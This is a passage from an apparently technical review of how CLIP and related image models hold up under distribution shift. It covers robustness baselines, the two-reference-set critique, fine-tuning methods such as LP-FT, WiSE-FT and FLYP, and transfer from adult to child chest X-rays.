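Part of CLIP's advantage comes from being able to change its list of classes. An ImageNet classifier has 1,000 fixed classes, and some test sets use others. Youtube-BB, for example, has a class "person", which ImageNet lacks. Taori and colleagues instead used the highest score among related ImageNet classes. For "person", these were baseball player, bridegroom and scuba diver, none of which fits a picture of someone at a desk.

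With CLIP, the tester can encode the word "person". Radford and colleagues tested CLIP first with ImageNet's class names on every test set, and then with each test set's own class names.

| Test set | Change in CLIP's accuracy with the set's own class names (points) |
|---|---|
| Youtube-BB | +26.9 |
| ImageNet-Vid | +8.3 |
| ObjectNet | +2.3 |
| ImageNetV2, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A | 0 |

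This raised effective robustness by about 5 points on average, with almost all of the gain coming from the two video sets. The gain is useful to someone using the classifier, but it comes from class names that fit each dataset better, while CLIP's image encoder is unchanged. The new names also don't explain the main result, because they made no difference on sketches, renditions or ImageNet-A, where CLIP leads by at least 35 points, and added only 2.3 points on ObjectNet, where it leads by 39.7.

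### ALIGN and BASIC

Two groups of researchers soon got similar results with larger models. *Scaling Up Visual and Vision-Language Representation Learning With Noisy Text Supervision* (2021) introduced ALIGN, trained on about 1.8 billion image-text pairs with very little filtering. Pham and colleagues then extended ALIGN's data to 6.6 billion pairs to train BASIC, a model with 3 billion weights. ALIGN matches CLIP on ImageNetV2 (70.1%), does better on ImageNet-R (92.2%) and ImageNet-Sketch (64.8%), and does slightly worse on ImageNet-A (75.8%). BASIC scores higher than both on every set, with 95.7% on ImageNet-R and 76.1% on ImageNet-Sketch.

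BASIC is also more accurate on ImageNet itself, so its higher scores do not necessarily mean it is more robust. As a rough check, the table applies the baseline from Crabbé and colleagues to the average over the five shifted sets.

| Model | ImageNet (%) | Average under shift (%) | Predicted by the baseline (%) | Effective robustness (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 76.2 | 32.5 | 35.3 | −2.8 |
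| CLIP | 76.2 | 73.7 | 35.3 | 38.4 |
| ALIGN | 76.4 | 75.0 | 35.5 | 39.5 |
| BASIC | 85.7 | 84.1 | 46.8 | 37.3 |

By this measure, CLIP, ALIGN and BASIC are about equally robust. BASIC was trained on about 16 times as many image-text pairs as CLIP and is more accurate on both ordinary and shifted images, but it is no further above the baseline. ALIGN's image encoder is an EfficientNet, a convolutional network, so the advantage over the baseline does not depend on CLIP's vision transformer. ALIGN and BASIC are not fully independent replications, because BASIC's training data include ALIGN's.

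More training compute reduced CLIP models' error on shifted images, but by different amounts for different training collections. *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* (2022) models error as $E = \beta C^{\alpha}$, where $C$ is training compute. For models trained on LAION, a public collection of web images with text, $\alpha$ is −0.11 on ImageNet and −0.13 on its shifted variants, so ten times the compute cuts error by about 22% and 26% respectively. For OpenAI's own CLIP models, the exponents are −0.16 and −0.24, which give cuts of about 31% and 42%.

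### Which accuracy is in-distribution for CLIP?

All of these comparisons use ImageNet accuracy as the starting point. This makes sense for a ResNet trained on ImageNet, because the ImageNet validation set is in-distribution for it. CLIP was trained on other images, so ImageNet is itself a shifted test set for CLIP, though perhaps a mild one.

Shi and colleagues argue that this can make a model look robust when it is not. A model usually does somewhat worse on a test set that doesn't match its training data. If CLIP's ImageNet accuracy is low for that reason, the baseline also predicts low accuracy under shift, and CLIP easily exceeds that prediction.

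Shi and colleagues tested this with models whose training data they knew. One group had 36 models trained on ImageNet, and the other had 13 CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M, a set of 15 million captioned pictures from Flickr. The ImageNet group included some CLIP models, which Shi and colleagues had trained with captions of the form "A photo of a" plus the class name. The shifted test set was ImageNetV2.

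With ImageNet accuracy as the reference, the YFCC models mostly lay above the ImageNet models and seemed more robust. When Shi and colleagues switched the reference to a test set made from YFCC pictures, the ImageNet models mostly lay above the YFCC models. Each group looked more robust when the reference came from the other group's training data, even though the models and their predictions on ImageNetV2 had not changed.

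The same thing happens with models trained without text. Shi and colleagues compared ordinary classifiers trained on ImageNet with ones trained on CIFAR-10, testing both on three shifted versions of CIFAR-10. With CIFAR-10 accuracy as the only reference, the ImageNet models had an average effective robustness of 2.58 points. With accuracy on both datasets as the reference, it was 0.04 points. So the choice of reference can produce an apparent advantage even without CLIP's training method.

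### Predicting from two reference sets

As a remedy, Shi and colleagues propose predicting accuracy under shift from two in-distribution accuracies, one for each training collection.

1. They prepare a test set for each training collection. ImageNet already has one. YFCC and LAION have captions but no class labels, so Shi and colleagues assign labels automatically by looking for ImageNet class names in the captions, and hold some of these pictures out as a test set with equal numbers per class.
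2. They train many models on different fractions of each collection and on mixtures of the two, so that the models cover a wide range of accuracies. They also restrict all the tests to the classes that the test sets share.
3. They fit one surface to all the models together:

$$\beta(x, y) = \mathrm{expit}(w_x\,\mathrm{logit}(x) + w_y\,\mathrm{logit}(y) + b)$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are a model's accuracies on the two reference sets, and $w_x$, $w_y$ and $b$ come from an ordinary least-squares fit. The surface is a plane on the logit scale, whereas the older method used a line.

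4. They subtract the predicted accuracy from the real one, as before:

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{shift}}(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f), \mathrm{acc}_2(f))$$

Take two made-up models. Model A, trained on ImageNet, scores 70% on ImageNet and 50% on the web test set. Model B, trained on web images, scores 50% on ImageNet and 70% on the web test set. Both score 45% on sketches. Judged by ImageNet accuracy alone, B looks more robust, since it reaches the same 45% from a lower starting point. Judged by web accuracy alone, A does. With $w_x = w_y = 0.5$ and $b = -0.62$, the plane gives the same prediction for both:

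$$0.5 \times 0.847 + 0.5 \times 0 - 0.62 = -0.196, \qquad \mathrm{expit}(-0.196) = 0.45$$

Both models do as well as predicted, so neither has any effective robustness.

The next table gives Shi and colleagues' averages over ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet. Their baseline fit includes the CLIP models, whereas Taori and colleagues fitted theirs only to standard ImageNet models. A score of zero is therefore typical of the whole pool, and the important figure is the difference between the groups.

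| Comparison | Trained on | Models | Effective robustness, ImageNet reference only | Effective robustness, both references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet and YFCC | ImageNet | 36 | −1.57 | 0.07 |
| ImageNet and YFCC | YFCC | 13 | 2.59 | 0.77 |
| ImageNet and YFCC | a mixture | 54 | 0.73 | −0.03 |
| ImageNet and LAION | ImageNet | 37 | −5.05 | −0.02 |
| ImageNet and LAION | LAION | 14 | 5.96 | 0.00 |
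| ImageNet and LAION | a mixture | 56 | 3.32 | 0.16 |

The YFCC models' lead over the ImageNet models shrank from 4.2 points to 0.7, and the LAION models' lead from 11.0 points to almost zero. Predictions of accuracy on renditions also improved greatly. In the LAION comparison, ImageNet accuracy alone explained 22% of the variation in ImageNet-R accuracy, while the two accuracies together explained 98%. On ImageNet-Sketch, the share explained rose from 28% to 94%.

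The models in the table are small by CLIP's standards, with ResNet image encoders trained on at most 15 million image-text pairs, so Shi and colleagues also scored some downloaded models that were not used in the fit. CLIP models that others had trained on LAION had an average effective robustness of 22.6 points with the ImageNet reference and 1.3 points with both references. They kept a noticeable advantage on ImageNet-R, where their effective robustness fell from 39.8 points to 7.5. On ImageNet-Sketch, it fell from 38.9 to −1.3.

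SLIP, which adds SimCLR's self-supervised loss to CLIP's, kept more of its lead. The lead fell from 10.6 points to 3.2 for SLIP models trained on YFCC, and from 5.4 to −1.3 for CLIP models from the same researchers. The self-supervised loss might add some robustness of its own. Shi and colleagues decline to draw that conclusion, because SimCLR's distorted views may amount to a different set of training images, and the gains were not consistent across the test sets.

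### What the plane can hide

A plane could fit the ImageNet models and the LAION models well even if one group were more robust, so the close fit is limited evidence that they are equally robust. On the logit scale, models trained on one collection lie roughly on a line, and if the lines for two collections are parallel, a single plane can pass through both, however far apart they are. The mixtures and the downloaded models are a better test. Most of them lie near the plane, though the fit on ImageNet-R is imperfect for larger models.

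If the web images in LAION include drawings, a test set held out from LAION may include them too, and a model that has learned to recognise drawings will score higher on it. Adjusting for that score removes some of the advantage the comparison was meant to measure. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their shifted test sets may be more familiar to models trained on large web collections. They also assume that the two reference sets are closer to each other than to the shifted sets, and they have not tested what happens if this is false.

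The biggest practical limit is that the method requires knowing a model's training data. OpenAI never released CLIP's, so Shi and colleagues could not apply their measure to the model that started the debate. Based on their results, much of the original CLIP's 38 points of effective robustness would probably also disappear with a suitable second reference, but they have not shown this directly.

### The case for keeping ImageNet as the reference

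Crabbé and colleagues knew of this result and accept that no model in the study by Shi and colleagues stands out once YFCC is added as a reference. They kept ImageNet as the only reference because they wanted to explain a difference between models, and with ImageNet most zero-shot CLIP models are "without doubt significantly more robust" than fine-tuned or supervised ones. That is a choice of research question, and it does not answer the statistical objection.

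They added a second measure, the share of ImageNet accuracy that a model keeps on the shifted sets. Among the models in the first table, CLIP keeps 73.7 of 76.2 points, or 97%, and the ResNet-101 keeps 43%. Crabbé and colleagues applied both measures to models with five architectures and several training collections. Each time, zero-shot CLIP models ranked first, followed by the same models after fine-tuning on ImageNet, then supervised models, which typically lost more than half of their ImageNet accuracy. The ranking therefore does not depend on the logit line. This doesn't answer Shi and colleagues' objection, because both measures use ImageNet accuracy as the baseline, and a model that does poorly on ImageNet for lack of matching training data would look better on either one.

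The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they want to know different things. Effective robustness with ImageNet as the reference is useful to someone choosing between two released classifiers with 76% accuracy on ImageNet who wants to know which will do better on sketches. CLIP gets 60.2% of the sketches right and the ResNet-101 gets 25.2%, and the work of Shi and colleagues doesn't change that. The measure with two references is better for judging whether training on captions makes a model generalise better than its training images would lead one to expect, because it accounts for those images. It suggests that most of CLIP's advantage came from the training images.

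Two 2025 studies of spurious features, *SpurBreast* and *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, use neither measure and instead compare plain accuracies on different sets of images. The ImageNet measure is easy to apply to a new model because it needs only the model's test scores and an existing baseline. Shi and colleagues needed over 100 models for each pair of training collections, and they expect the amount of work to grow with every collection added.

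## From 2021: What fine-tuning does to robustness

CLIP scored highly under distribution shift without training on ImageNet's labels. People who need a classifier for a particular task usually have labelled images for it, and fine-tuning on them makes a model more accurate on similar images. It can also make the model less accurate on other kinds of images, so an advantage measured zero-shot may shrink before the model is used.

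### CLIP after training on ImageNet

Radford and colleagues used ImageNet's training images to fit a linear classifier to the image vectors of their best CLIP model. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, list its accuracy before and after:

| Test set | Zero-shot (%) | Linear classifier trained on ImageNet (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2 | 85.4 | +9.2 |
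| ImageNetV2 | 70.1 | 75.9 | +5.8 |
| ImageNet-A | 77.2 | 75.3 | −1.9 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 60.2 | 57.4 | −2.8 |
| ObjectNet | 70.0 | 66.2 | −3.8 |
| ImageNet-R | 88.9 | 84.2 | −4.7 |
| Average of the five shifted sets | 73.3 | 71.8 | −1.5 |

The gain carried over to ImageNetV2, which follows ImageNet's collection process, but accuracy fell on four other sets and hardly changed on the two video sets. Radford and colleagues noted that 9.2 points on ImageNet correspond to roughly three years of progress, and were surprised that such a large gain did not improve average accuracy under shift.

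The measured loss of effective robustness depends on the baseline. Radford and colleagues averaged over all seven shifts and found the advantage almost entirely gone, with the adapted CLIP about as robust as the best earlier ImageNet models. With the baseline from Crabbé and colleagues, applied to the five sets in the table, the loss is smaller, and effective robustness falls from 38.0 points before adaptation to 25.5 after. That baseline probably predicts too low an accuracy for a model with 85% on ImageNet, because it includes ImageNet-A.

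Radford and colleagues also trained classifiers on 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128 labelled images per class, and effective robustness shrank gradually as the number grew. Zero-shot CLIP was clearly more robust than a few-shot classifier with the same ImageNet accuracy. The image encoder stayed frozen throughout, so the new classifier alone caused the loss of robustness.

### Effective robustness rises, then falls

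In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet and computed effective robustness after every pass through the data. The networks had first learned from labels on ImageNet, the larger ImageNet-21k or Google's JFT set. For comparison, the team also trained networks of the same designs from random weights.

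In all the pretrained networks, effective robustness rose early in fine-tuning, peaked and then faded. Networks that started from random weights had no significant effective robustness at any time. The curve for the pretrained networks kept its shape when Andreassen and colleagues used other learning rates or a different loss, and when they trained only the last layer instead of the whole network.

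Accuracy under shift did not fall along the way. It kept rising together with in-distribution accuracy, but the baseline rose faster. For ImageNetV2, Andreassen and colleagues fitted the baseline

$$\beta(x) = \mathrm{expit}(0.9225 \cdot \mathrm{logit}(x) - 0.4896)$$

Suppose a network reaches 70% accuracy on ImageNet and 60% on ImageNetV2 halfway through fine-tuning. The line predicts 57.2% on ImageNetV2, so the network's effective robustness is 2.8 points. By the end of fine-tuning, it reaches 80% on ImageNet and 69% on ImageNetV2, where the line predicts 68.8%. Its effective robustness has fallen to 0.2 points, even though its accuracy on ImageNetV2 has risen by nine points. Someone who only wants the highest accuracy on ImageNetV2 would still be better off with the final network.

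Fine-tuning removed only part of the added robustness to drawings (ImageNet-R) and odd viewpoints (ObjectNet). One network pretrained on JFT ended at the baseline on ImageNetV2 but stayed above it on both of these datasets. Andreassen and colleagues could not explain the difference.

Larger networks and larger, more varied pretraining datasets usually gave higher peaks. Adding a stage of training on the narrower ImageNet dataset between ImageNet-21k and CIFAR-10 lowered the peak by about one point.

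Andreassen and colleagues matched JFT's classes to ImageNet's by hand, which let them test a JFT network on ImageNet without training it on ImageNet. On ImageNetV2, this purely supervised network had as much effective robustness as zero-shot CLIP, although its ImageNet accuracy was about five points lower. They concluded that zero-shot testing plays a large part in CLIP's result. A model evidently doesn't need captions to have effective robustness on ImageNetV2, but that is the mildest of the shifts, and the comparison provides little evidence about sketches.

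Reducing forgetting, the most obvious possible cause of the decline, did not help a ResNet-18 keep its effective robustness. The model, pretrained on ImageNet, fell from 69% to 39% accuracy on ImageNet while it learned CIFAR-10. When Andreassen and colleagues mixed ImageNet images into the training, it kept 63% accuracy on ImageNet, but its effective robustness was no higher than without them. Training on the hardest CIFAR-10 images did raise effective robustness, but it lowered accuracy. None of the remedies they tried preserved both effective robustness and accuracy.

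Networks at their peak also made unusual mistakes. Every standard model in the comparison misclassified the same 4.8% of ImageNet's validation images. The most accurate of the effectively robust networks got 10% of those images right, and zero-shot CLIP got about 8%. Andreassen and colleagues looked through the 237 of these images that their network got right and saw no pattern in them.

### How fine-tuning distorts good features

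Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, offer a mechanism. They study a network with two linear layers,

$$f(x) = v^\top B x$$

where $B$ is the encoder, which turns an input $x$ into a few features, and $v$ is the head, which turns the features into an output. Pretraining has supplied a good encoder $B_0$. The head is new, so it starts at zero or at random values. With the training inputs as the rows of $X$ and the correct outputs in $Y$, the squared error and its gradient with respect to the encoder are

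$$L(v,B) = \lVert XB^\top v - Y\rVert^2, \qquad \nabla_B L = 2v\,(XB^\top v - Y)^\top X$$

The argument then has four steps.

1. Take a direction $u$ at right angles to every training input, so that $Xu = 0$. The gradient ends in $X$, so $\nabla_B L\,u = 0$, and fine-tuning never changes the features $Bu$ for inputs in that direction.
2. In the directions that the training inputs do cover, the gradient is usually not zero, and the features change.
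3. The head changes at the same time and ends up fitting the altered features.
4. Under shift, inputs have parts in the untouched directions. Their features are still the old ones, and the head no longer fits them.

A toy example with two inputs shows the effect. The correct output is $x_1 + x_2$. The pretrained encoder computes this sum as its single feature, $b_1x_1 + b_2x_2$ with $b_1 = b_2 = 1$, and the head multiplies the feature by $v$. In all the training data $x_2$ is zero, as if $x_1$ stood for what photographs contain and $x_2$ for what only drawings contain.

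A linear probe changes only $v$. It arrives at $v = 1$ and is right everywhere, including on inputs it has never met. Fine-tuning from $v = 0$ raises $v$ and $b_1$ together until their product is 1. Training in very small steps keeps $b_1^2 - v^2$ at its starting value of 1, which leads to $v \approx 0.79$ and $b_1 \approx 1.27$, while $b_2$ stays at 1. The network now computes

$$0.79\,(1.27x_1 + x_2) \approx x_1 + 0.79x_2$$

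It fits every training example, but for $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 1$ it returns 0.79 instead of 1.

Kumar and colleagues prove more generally that if the pretrained features are good enough and the shifted data extend beyond the directions spanned by the training data, the error of fine-tuning under shift stays above a fixed bound throughout training, so stopping early cannot remove it. The bound grows with $\varphi^2 = |(v_0^\top v_\star)^2 - (v_\star^\top v_\star)^2|$, which measures how far the starting head $v_0$ is from the ideal head $v_\star$. Linear probing cannot adjust the features, so when they are imperfect it does worse in-distribution than fine-tuning.

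The remedy that follows from $\varphi$ is to train a linear probe first and then fine-tune the whole network from there, which Kumar and colleagues call LP-FT. In the made-up case, fine-tuning would start at $v = 1$, where the error and the gradient are both zero, so nothing would change. With real features the error is not zero, but the head starts closer to a good solution and the encoder changes less.

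They tested the three procedures on ten shifts. They used a CLIP vision transformer for the ImageNet sets and ResNet-50s pretrained with CLIP or MoCo for the others. MoCo is a self-supervised method that, like SimCLR, contrasts views of images.

| Test (accuracy in %) | Fine-tuning | Linear probe | Linear probe, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution, average of 6 | 85.1 | 82.9 | 85.7 |
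| Under shift, average of 10 | 59.3 | 66.2 | 68.9 |
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1, a repeat of the collection | 92.3 | 82.7 | 93.5 |
| CIFAR-10 to STL, another set with the same classes | 82.4 | 85.1 | 90.7 |
| Animals, new subtypes of each class | 77.8 | 82.2 | 82.6 |
| Broader categories, new subtypes | 60.7 | 63.2 | 62.3 |
| Sketches to photographs, clip art and paintings | 55.5 | 79.7 | 80.7 |
| Satellite images, North America to Africa and Europe | 32.0 | 36.6 | 36.8 |

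On average, linear probing scored 2.2 points lower than fine-tuning in-distribution and 6.9 points higher under shift. Its lead was 18 to 24 points on each of three test sets (the sketch-trained classifier's, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A) but averaged only 1.2 points over the other seven. Fine-tuning was better on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, the two sets that most closely repeat the training data. LP-FT had the best average both in-distribution and under shift.

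The CIFAR-10.1 result also fits what Andreassen and colleagues found. On their baseline, the fine-tuned model, with 97.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, should score 92.5% on CIFAR-10.1, and the linear probe, with 91.8%, should score 82.3%. Both come within half a point of those scores. Under this mild shift, then, the ten-point gap between them reflects their accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the choice of method made no difference to effective robustness.

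Kumar and colleagues also checked the mechanism. On the animal photographs, fine-tuning moved the features of in-distribution images by an average of 0.0188 and those of shifted images by 0.0167. In-distribution features moved more, as the theory predicts, but the difference is small, whereas in the theory's pure form some features don't move at all. LP-FT had a much clearer effect, moving both groups about twenty times less than fine-tuning did. Stopping each fine-tuning run when it did best on the shifted images helped only slightly, bringing average accuracy to 61.3%, against 67.1% for linear probing.

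The advantage of linear probing also depends on the quality of the encoder. With an older version of MoCo, which was ten points less accurate on ImageNet, fine-tuning beat linear probing on the animal photographs under shift, by 71% to 66%. Linear probing also did worse in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025), which tested seven ways of fine-tuning with training images in six styles, including photographs, infographics and quick drawings. It had the lowest robustness outside the training style, at 61%, and full fine-tuning had the highest, at 73%. The other methods that changed the encoder were about as robust as one another. A frozen encoder is therefore a sensible choice only if its features already suit the task, which the user often can't know without labelled images from the new setting.

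### Averaging the old and new weights

Freezing the encoder did not protect CLIP when Radford and colleagues trained a classifier on top of it. Wortsman and colleagues instead let fine-tuning run its course and then go part of the way back. If $\theta_{\text{zero-shot}}$ stands for all the weights of the zero-shot model and $\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}}$ for those of the fine-tuned one, their method, WiSE-FT, uses

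$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{zero-shot}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}}$$

Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives the original model, and $\alpha = 1$ gives the fine-tuned one. The result is a single network of the same size as the original, so running it takes no extra compute.

If fine-tuning changes only the final classifier, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the two models' scores. Suppose the zero-shot model scores a sketch of a dog 22 for "dog" and 21 for "cat", and the fine-tuned model scores it 19.5 and 20. The averages are 20.75 and 20.5, so "dog" wins, because the gap between the two scores was larger in the model that was right. Wortsman and colleagues found evidence that the gains come from the two models being right about different images.

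It is less obvious why averaging works when fine-tuning has changed every layer. Averaging the weights of two unrelated networks usually produces a network no better than one with random weights. But the zero-shot and fine-tuned models share a starting point, and Wortsman and colleagues found that accuracy stays high all along the straight line between their weights, though they leave open exactly why.

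They recommend $\alpha = 0.5$ when nothing is known about the coming shift, since it was close to the best value in most of their experiments. On ImageNet and its five shifted sets, the averaged CLIP was 4 to 6 points more accurate under shift than earlier methods, and its ImageNet accuracy was 1.6 points higher. It also beat the zero-shot model under shift, by 1 to 9 points. With $\alpha = 0.5$ on six other shifts, the gains over plain fine-tuning were:

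| Shift | Gain under shift (points) |
|---|---|
| Satellite images | 3.5 |
| Wildlife cameras | 6.2 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 1.7 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 2.1 |
| Video frames, ImageNet-Vid-Robust | 9.0 |
| Video frames, YTBB-Robust | 23.2 |

In-distribution accuracy fell by at most 0.3 points on any of them. The method also worked for ALIGN, BASIC and a vision transformer pretrained on JFT's labels, so it does not depend on captions.

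Averaging also makes the choice of fine-tuning settings matter less. Wortsman and colleagues noticed that small changes in settings such as the learning rate made large differences to accuracy under shift, and that they could not identify the best settings from accuracy on the task itself. Aggressive fine-tuning gave higher accuracy on the task but could be much less accurate on shifted images, a problem users can't detect if they have no shifted images to test on.

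*Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) found a limit to this averaging. When CLIP was fine-tuned on partly masked images and then averaged with the zero-shot model, an intermediate $\alpha$ no longer beat the fine-tuned model on both kinds of image. The paper suggests that this training had moved the weights too far from the region where linear interpolation stays accurate.

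### Keeping the original loss

The methods so far replace CLIP's contrastive loss with cross-entropy over classes. *Finetune like you pretrain* (Goyal, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) keeps the contrastive loss. Its method, FLYP, turns each label into a description such as "a photo of a small dog", pairs it with the image and continues training both encoders on these pairs, as in pretraining. At test time, FLYP classifies images the same way zero-shot CLIP does.

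Averaged over seven shifted sets, FLYP was 4.2 points more accurate than plain fine-tuning and just over a point more accurate than LP-FT. In-distribution, its leads were 1.8 and 1.2 points. Weight averaging helped every method, and with it FLYP still led LP-FT by 1.3 points and WiSE-FT by 2 points under shift on ImageNet. FLYP's gains are much smaller than LP-FT's gain over plain fine-tuning in the tests by Kumar and colleagues. Part of the reason is probably that Goyal and colleagues gave plain fine-tuning a stronger starting point by setting the new classifier to the zero-shot text vectors instead of random values.

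The researchers could not explain why the original contrastive loss works better. The extra trainable weights are not the reason, because training both encoders with cross-entropy, using the text vectors as the classifier, did worse. Careful handling of the batches is not the reason either. A batch often contains several dogs, and the contrastive loss then treats one dog's description as wrong for another dog, but correcting this lowered accuracy.

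Self-supervised models lack the text encoder that FLYP needs and the useful starting classifier that WiSE-FT needs. *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023), which compares models trained with few labels, had to adapt WiSE-FT for them by averaging a linear-probed model with an LP-FT model. Vision-language models thus have more ways to keep their robustness during fine-tuning, whether or not their image encoders are better.

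### Wildlife cameras, satellites and tissue samples

Most of these experiments use everyday photographs, which CLIP's web training images cover well. WILDS, a collection of datasets with natural shifts, includes more specialised images. iWildCam contains camera-trap photos of animals in 182 classes, and its test images come from different cameras, with different backgrounds and lighting. FMoW contains satellite images in 62 land-use classes, and its test images come from different years and regions.

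Goyal and colleagues report that a large CLIP model trained with FLYP beat the best earlier result on iWildCam, which came from averaging more than 70 fine-tuned models, by 2.3 points on familiar cameras and 2.7 on new ones. Kumar and colleagues ran tests on satellite images, using a self-supervised encoder trained on unlabelled satellite pictures. Fine-tuning was 7.4 points better than the linear probe in North America but 4.6 points worse in Africa and Europe, so self-supervised models face the same trade-off as CLIP. These results compare ways of fine-tuning a given encoder, so they can't be used to rank the three kinds of training.

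CLIP's zero-shot ability can disappear on specialised images. *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* reports zero-shot accuracy on Camelyon17's tissue images of 50.5% for the familiar hospitals and 51.6% for the new one, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy doesn't fall under shift because it is close to chance in both places, so the model would appear perfectly robust on any measure based on the size of the drop.

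The ranking of methods can also change when labels are few. Kumar and colleagues cite an earlier finding that linear probing can beat fine-tuning even in-distribution when there are very few examples, while fine-tuning won on all 11 datasets tested once each class had more than 30. For CLIP, Goyal and colleagues found that keeping the original loss, as FLYP does, helped most when labels were few. On two-class tasks with few examples, FLYP led the other methods by 4.4 points at judging the sentiment of written text in images and by 3.8 points at finding tumours in tissue images.

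### From adult to child chest X-rays

Inácio, Proença and Neves (2026), in *From Adults to Children*, compared all three kinds of training. They trained eight models to find diseases in chest X-rays of adults and tested them on X-rays of children. Two are convolutional networks pretrained on labelled everyday photographs. The other six are foundation models, which others had pretrained on large collections for use in many tasks. Inácio and colleagues removed the text encoder from each model that had one and gave every image encoder the same kind of classifier.

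The table gives the models' AUROC on children's X-rays, averaged over five labels. AUROC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen image with the finding a higher score than one without it, so guessing yields 50%. Partial fine-tuning changes only the classifier and the last block of the encoder.

| Model | Pretrained on | Linear probe | Partial fine-tuning | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
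| DenseNet-121 | everyday photographs with labels | 56.1 | 63.1 | 66.4 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | everyday photographs with labels | 46.8 | 50.4 | 50.8 |
| CLIP | web images with text | 53.0 | 50.7 | 68.5 |
| DINOv2 | general images alone | 57.2 | 73.4 | 71.1 |
| BiomedCLIP | biomedical images with text | 75.0 | 74.3 | 71.8 |
| MedCLIP | medical images with text | 79.3 | 76.8 | 76.5 |
| BioViL-T | chest X-rays with reports | 39.2 | 58.3 | 68.2 |
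| RAD-DINO | chest X-rays alone | 79.2 | 79.8 | 78.8 |

All eight models did worse on children than on adults, by at least ten points. With linear probes, the three best models were far ahead of the supervised networks, and all three had trained on medical images. CLIP, which had not, fell below the supervised DenseNet-121. The ranking from everyday photographs does not hold on these images, and the subject of the pretraining images seems to matter more than whether they came with text. MedCLIP, which learned from text, and RAD-DINO, which did not, scored almost the same with linear probes.

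DINOv2 and RAD-DINO are the most closely matched pair. They have the same architecture and size, and both trained without text, but RAD-DINO trained on chest X-rays. It leads DINOv2 by 22 points with a linear probe and by under 8 after full fine-tuning. However, medical pretraining does not guarantee a good score. BioViL-T, which had trained on X-rays with their reports, scored worse than chance on children with a linear probe, despite scoring 80.7% on adults. It is also the only foundation model of the six with a ResNet encoder, and Inácio and colleagues could not tell whether the encoder or the training caused the low score.

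Full fine-tuning narrowed the gap between models. DenseNet-121 rose to 66.4%, close to CLIP and BioViL-T, though still below the average score of every foundation model. Its results had a standard deviation of 7.9 points across three training runs, so its exact rank means little. Averaged over all eight models, the score on children rose from 60.7% with linear probes to 69.0% with full fine-tuning. Kumar and colleagues found the opposite on average, but the results agree with their condition about good features. The general-purpose encoders, which fit X-rays poorly, gained most from full fine-tuning, as did BioViL-T, while MedCLIP and BiomedCLIP did best with their encoders frozen.

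Age may not be the only cause of the drop. The adult and child X-rays come from different collections, which also differ in equipment and labelling. Three radiologists labelled each adult training image, while one labelled each child's image. Some diseases are also rare among the children, which makes the scores for those labels unreliable.

### Failures that pretraining can and cannot repair

Pretraining thus helps a good deal under some shifts and hardly at all under others. Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, explain this by separating two reasons why a classifier fails. It may extrapolate poorly to images unlike any in its task's training data, or it may have learned to rely on a spurious feature because that data is biased. Their rule of thumb is that pretraining can help with poor extrapolation but not with biased data.

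A linear classifier shows why. Each step of training adds some combination of the training inputs to its weights, so the weights change only in the directions that those inputs span. If the training loss has a single best solution within those directions, the final weights are

$$w = w_{\text{data}} + P_\perp w_0$$

where $w_{\text{data}}$ is that solution, $w_0$ is the starting point that pretraining supplied and $P_\perp$ keeps only the part of it at right angles to all the training inputs. Whatever pretraining had put into the other directions, the task's own data overwrite.

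If a pretrained model is fine-tuned on photographs of sea turtles in the sea and tortoises on land, it can keep what it already knew about drawings, because the photographs contain no information about pencil lines. But blue water separates the two classes almost perfectly in these photographs, so the model will learn to use it, no matter how many turtles on beaches it saw in pretraining.

The work of Kumar and colleagues suggests that the first half of this account is too simple for real networks. When the encoder and the head change together, knowledge in the untouched directions can also degrade, as it did for $x_2$ in the made-up case. Pretraining makes good extrapolation possible, but careless fine-tuning can still remove that benefit.

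Cohen-Wang and colleagues find that the benefits of pretraining and of methods against spurious features add to each other, because the two address different failures. They also find that fine-tuning on a very small set without the bias can give a more robust model than fine-tuning on a large and varied set with it. In the turtle example, a few dozen photographs with the backgrounds balanced between the classes could make the model more robust than thousands taken in the usual places, because the pretrained model already supplies much of the variety that the small set lacks.

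## From 2022: Experiments that separate the captions from the images

Fine-tuning can keep or destroy the robustness a model gained in pretraining, but it doesn't explain where CLIP's robustness came from. In 2022, researchers began to separately vary CLIP's images, captions, loss and classification method. Some kept the images and replaced the captions with class labels, while others kept the training method and changed the source of the images.

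### Captions and labels on the same ImageNet pictures

*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) examines five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the number of training images, the choice of those images, the captions, the text prompts used at test time, and the contrastive loss. To test the captions, the team needed images with both a class label and text written by ordinary people. Many ImageNet images come from Flickr, and an older ImageNet release lists their web addresses, so the team retrieved the original titles, descriptions and tags. A picture of a payphone, for example, has the title "A Phone Call at Night" and tags such as "phone" and "telephone". The resulting dataset, ImageNet-Captions, covers 463,622 of ImageNet's training images, and the text contains the name of the image's class for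 94% of them.

Fang and colleagues trained a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder on these pictures and captions. They then trained the same image encoder on the same pictures with class labels instead of captions. They repeated both experiments on smaller parts of the collection, which let them compare models with similar ImageNet accuracy.

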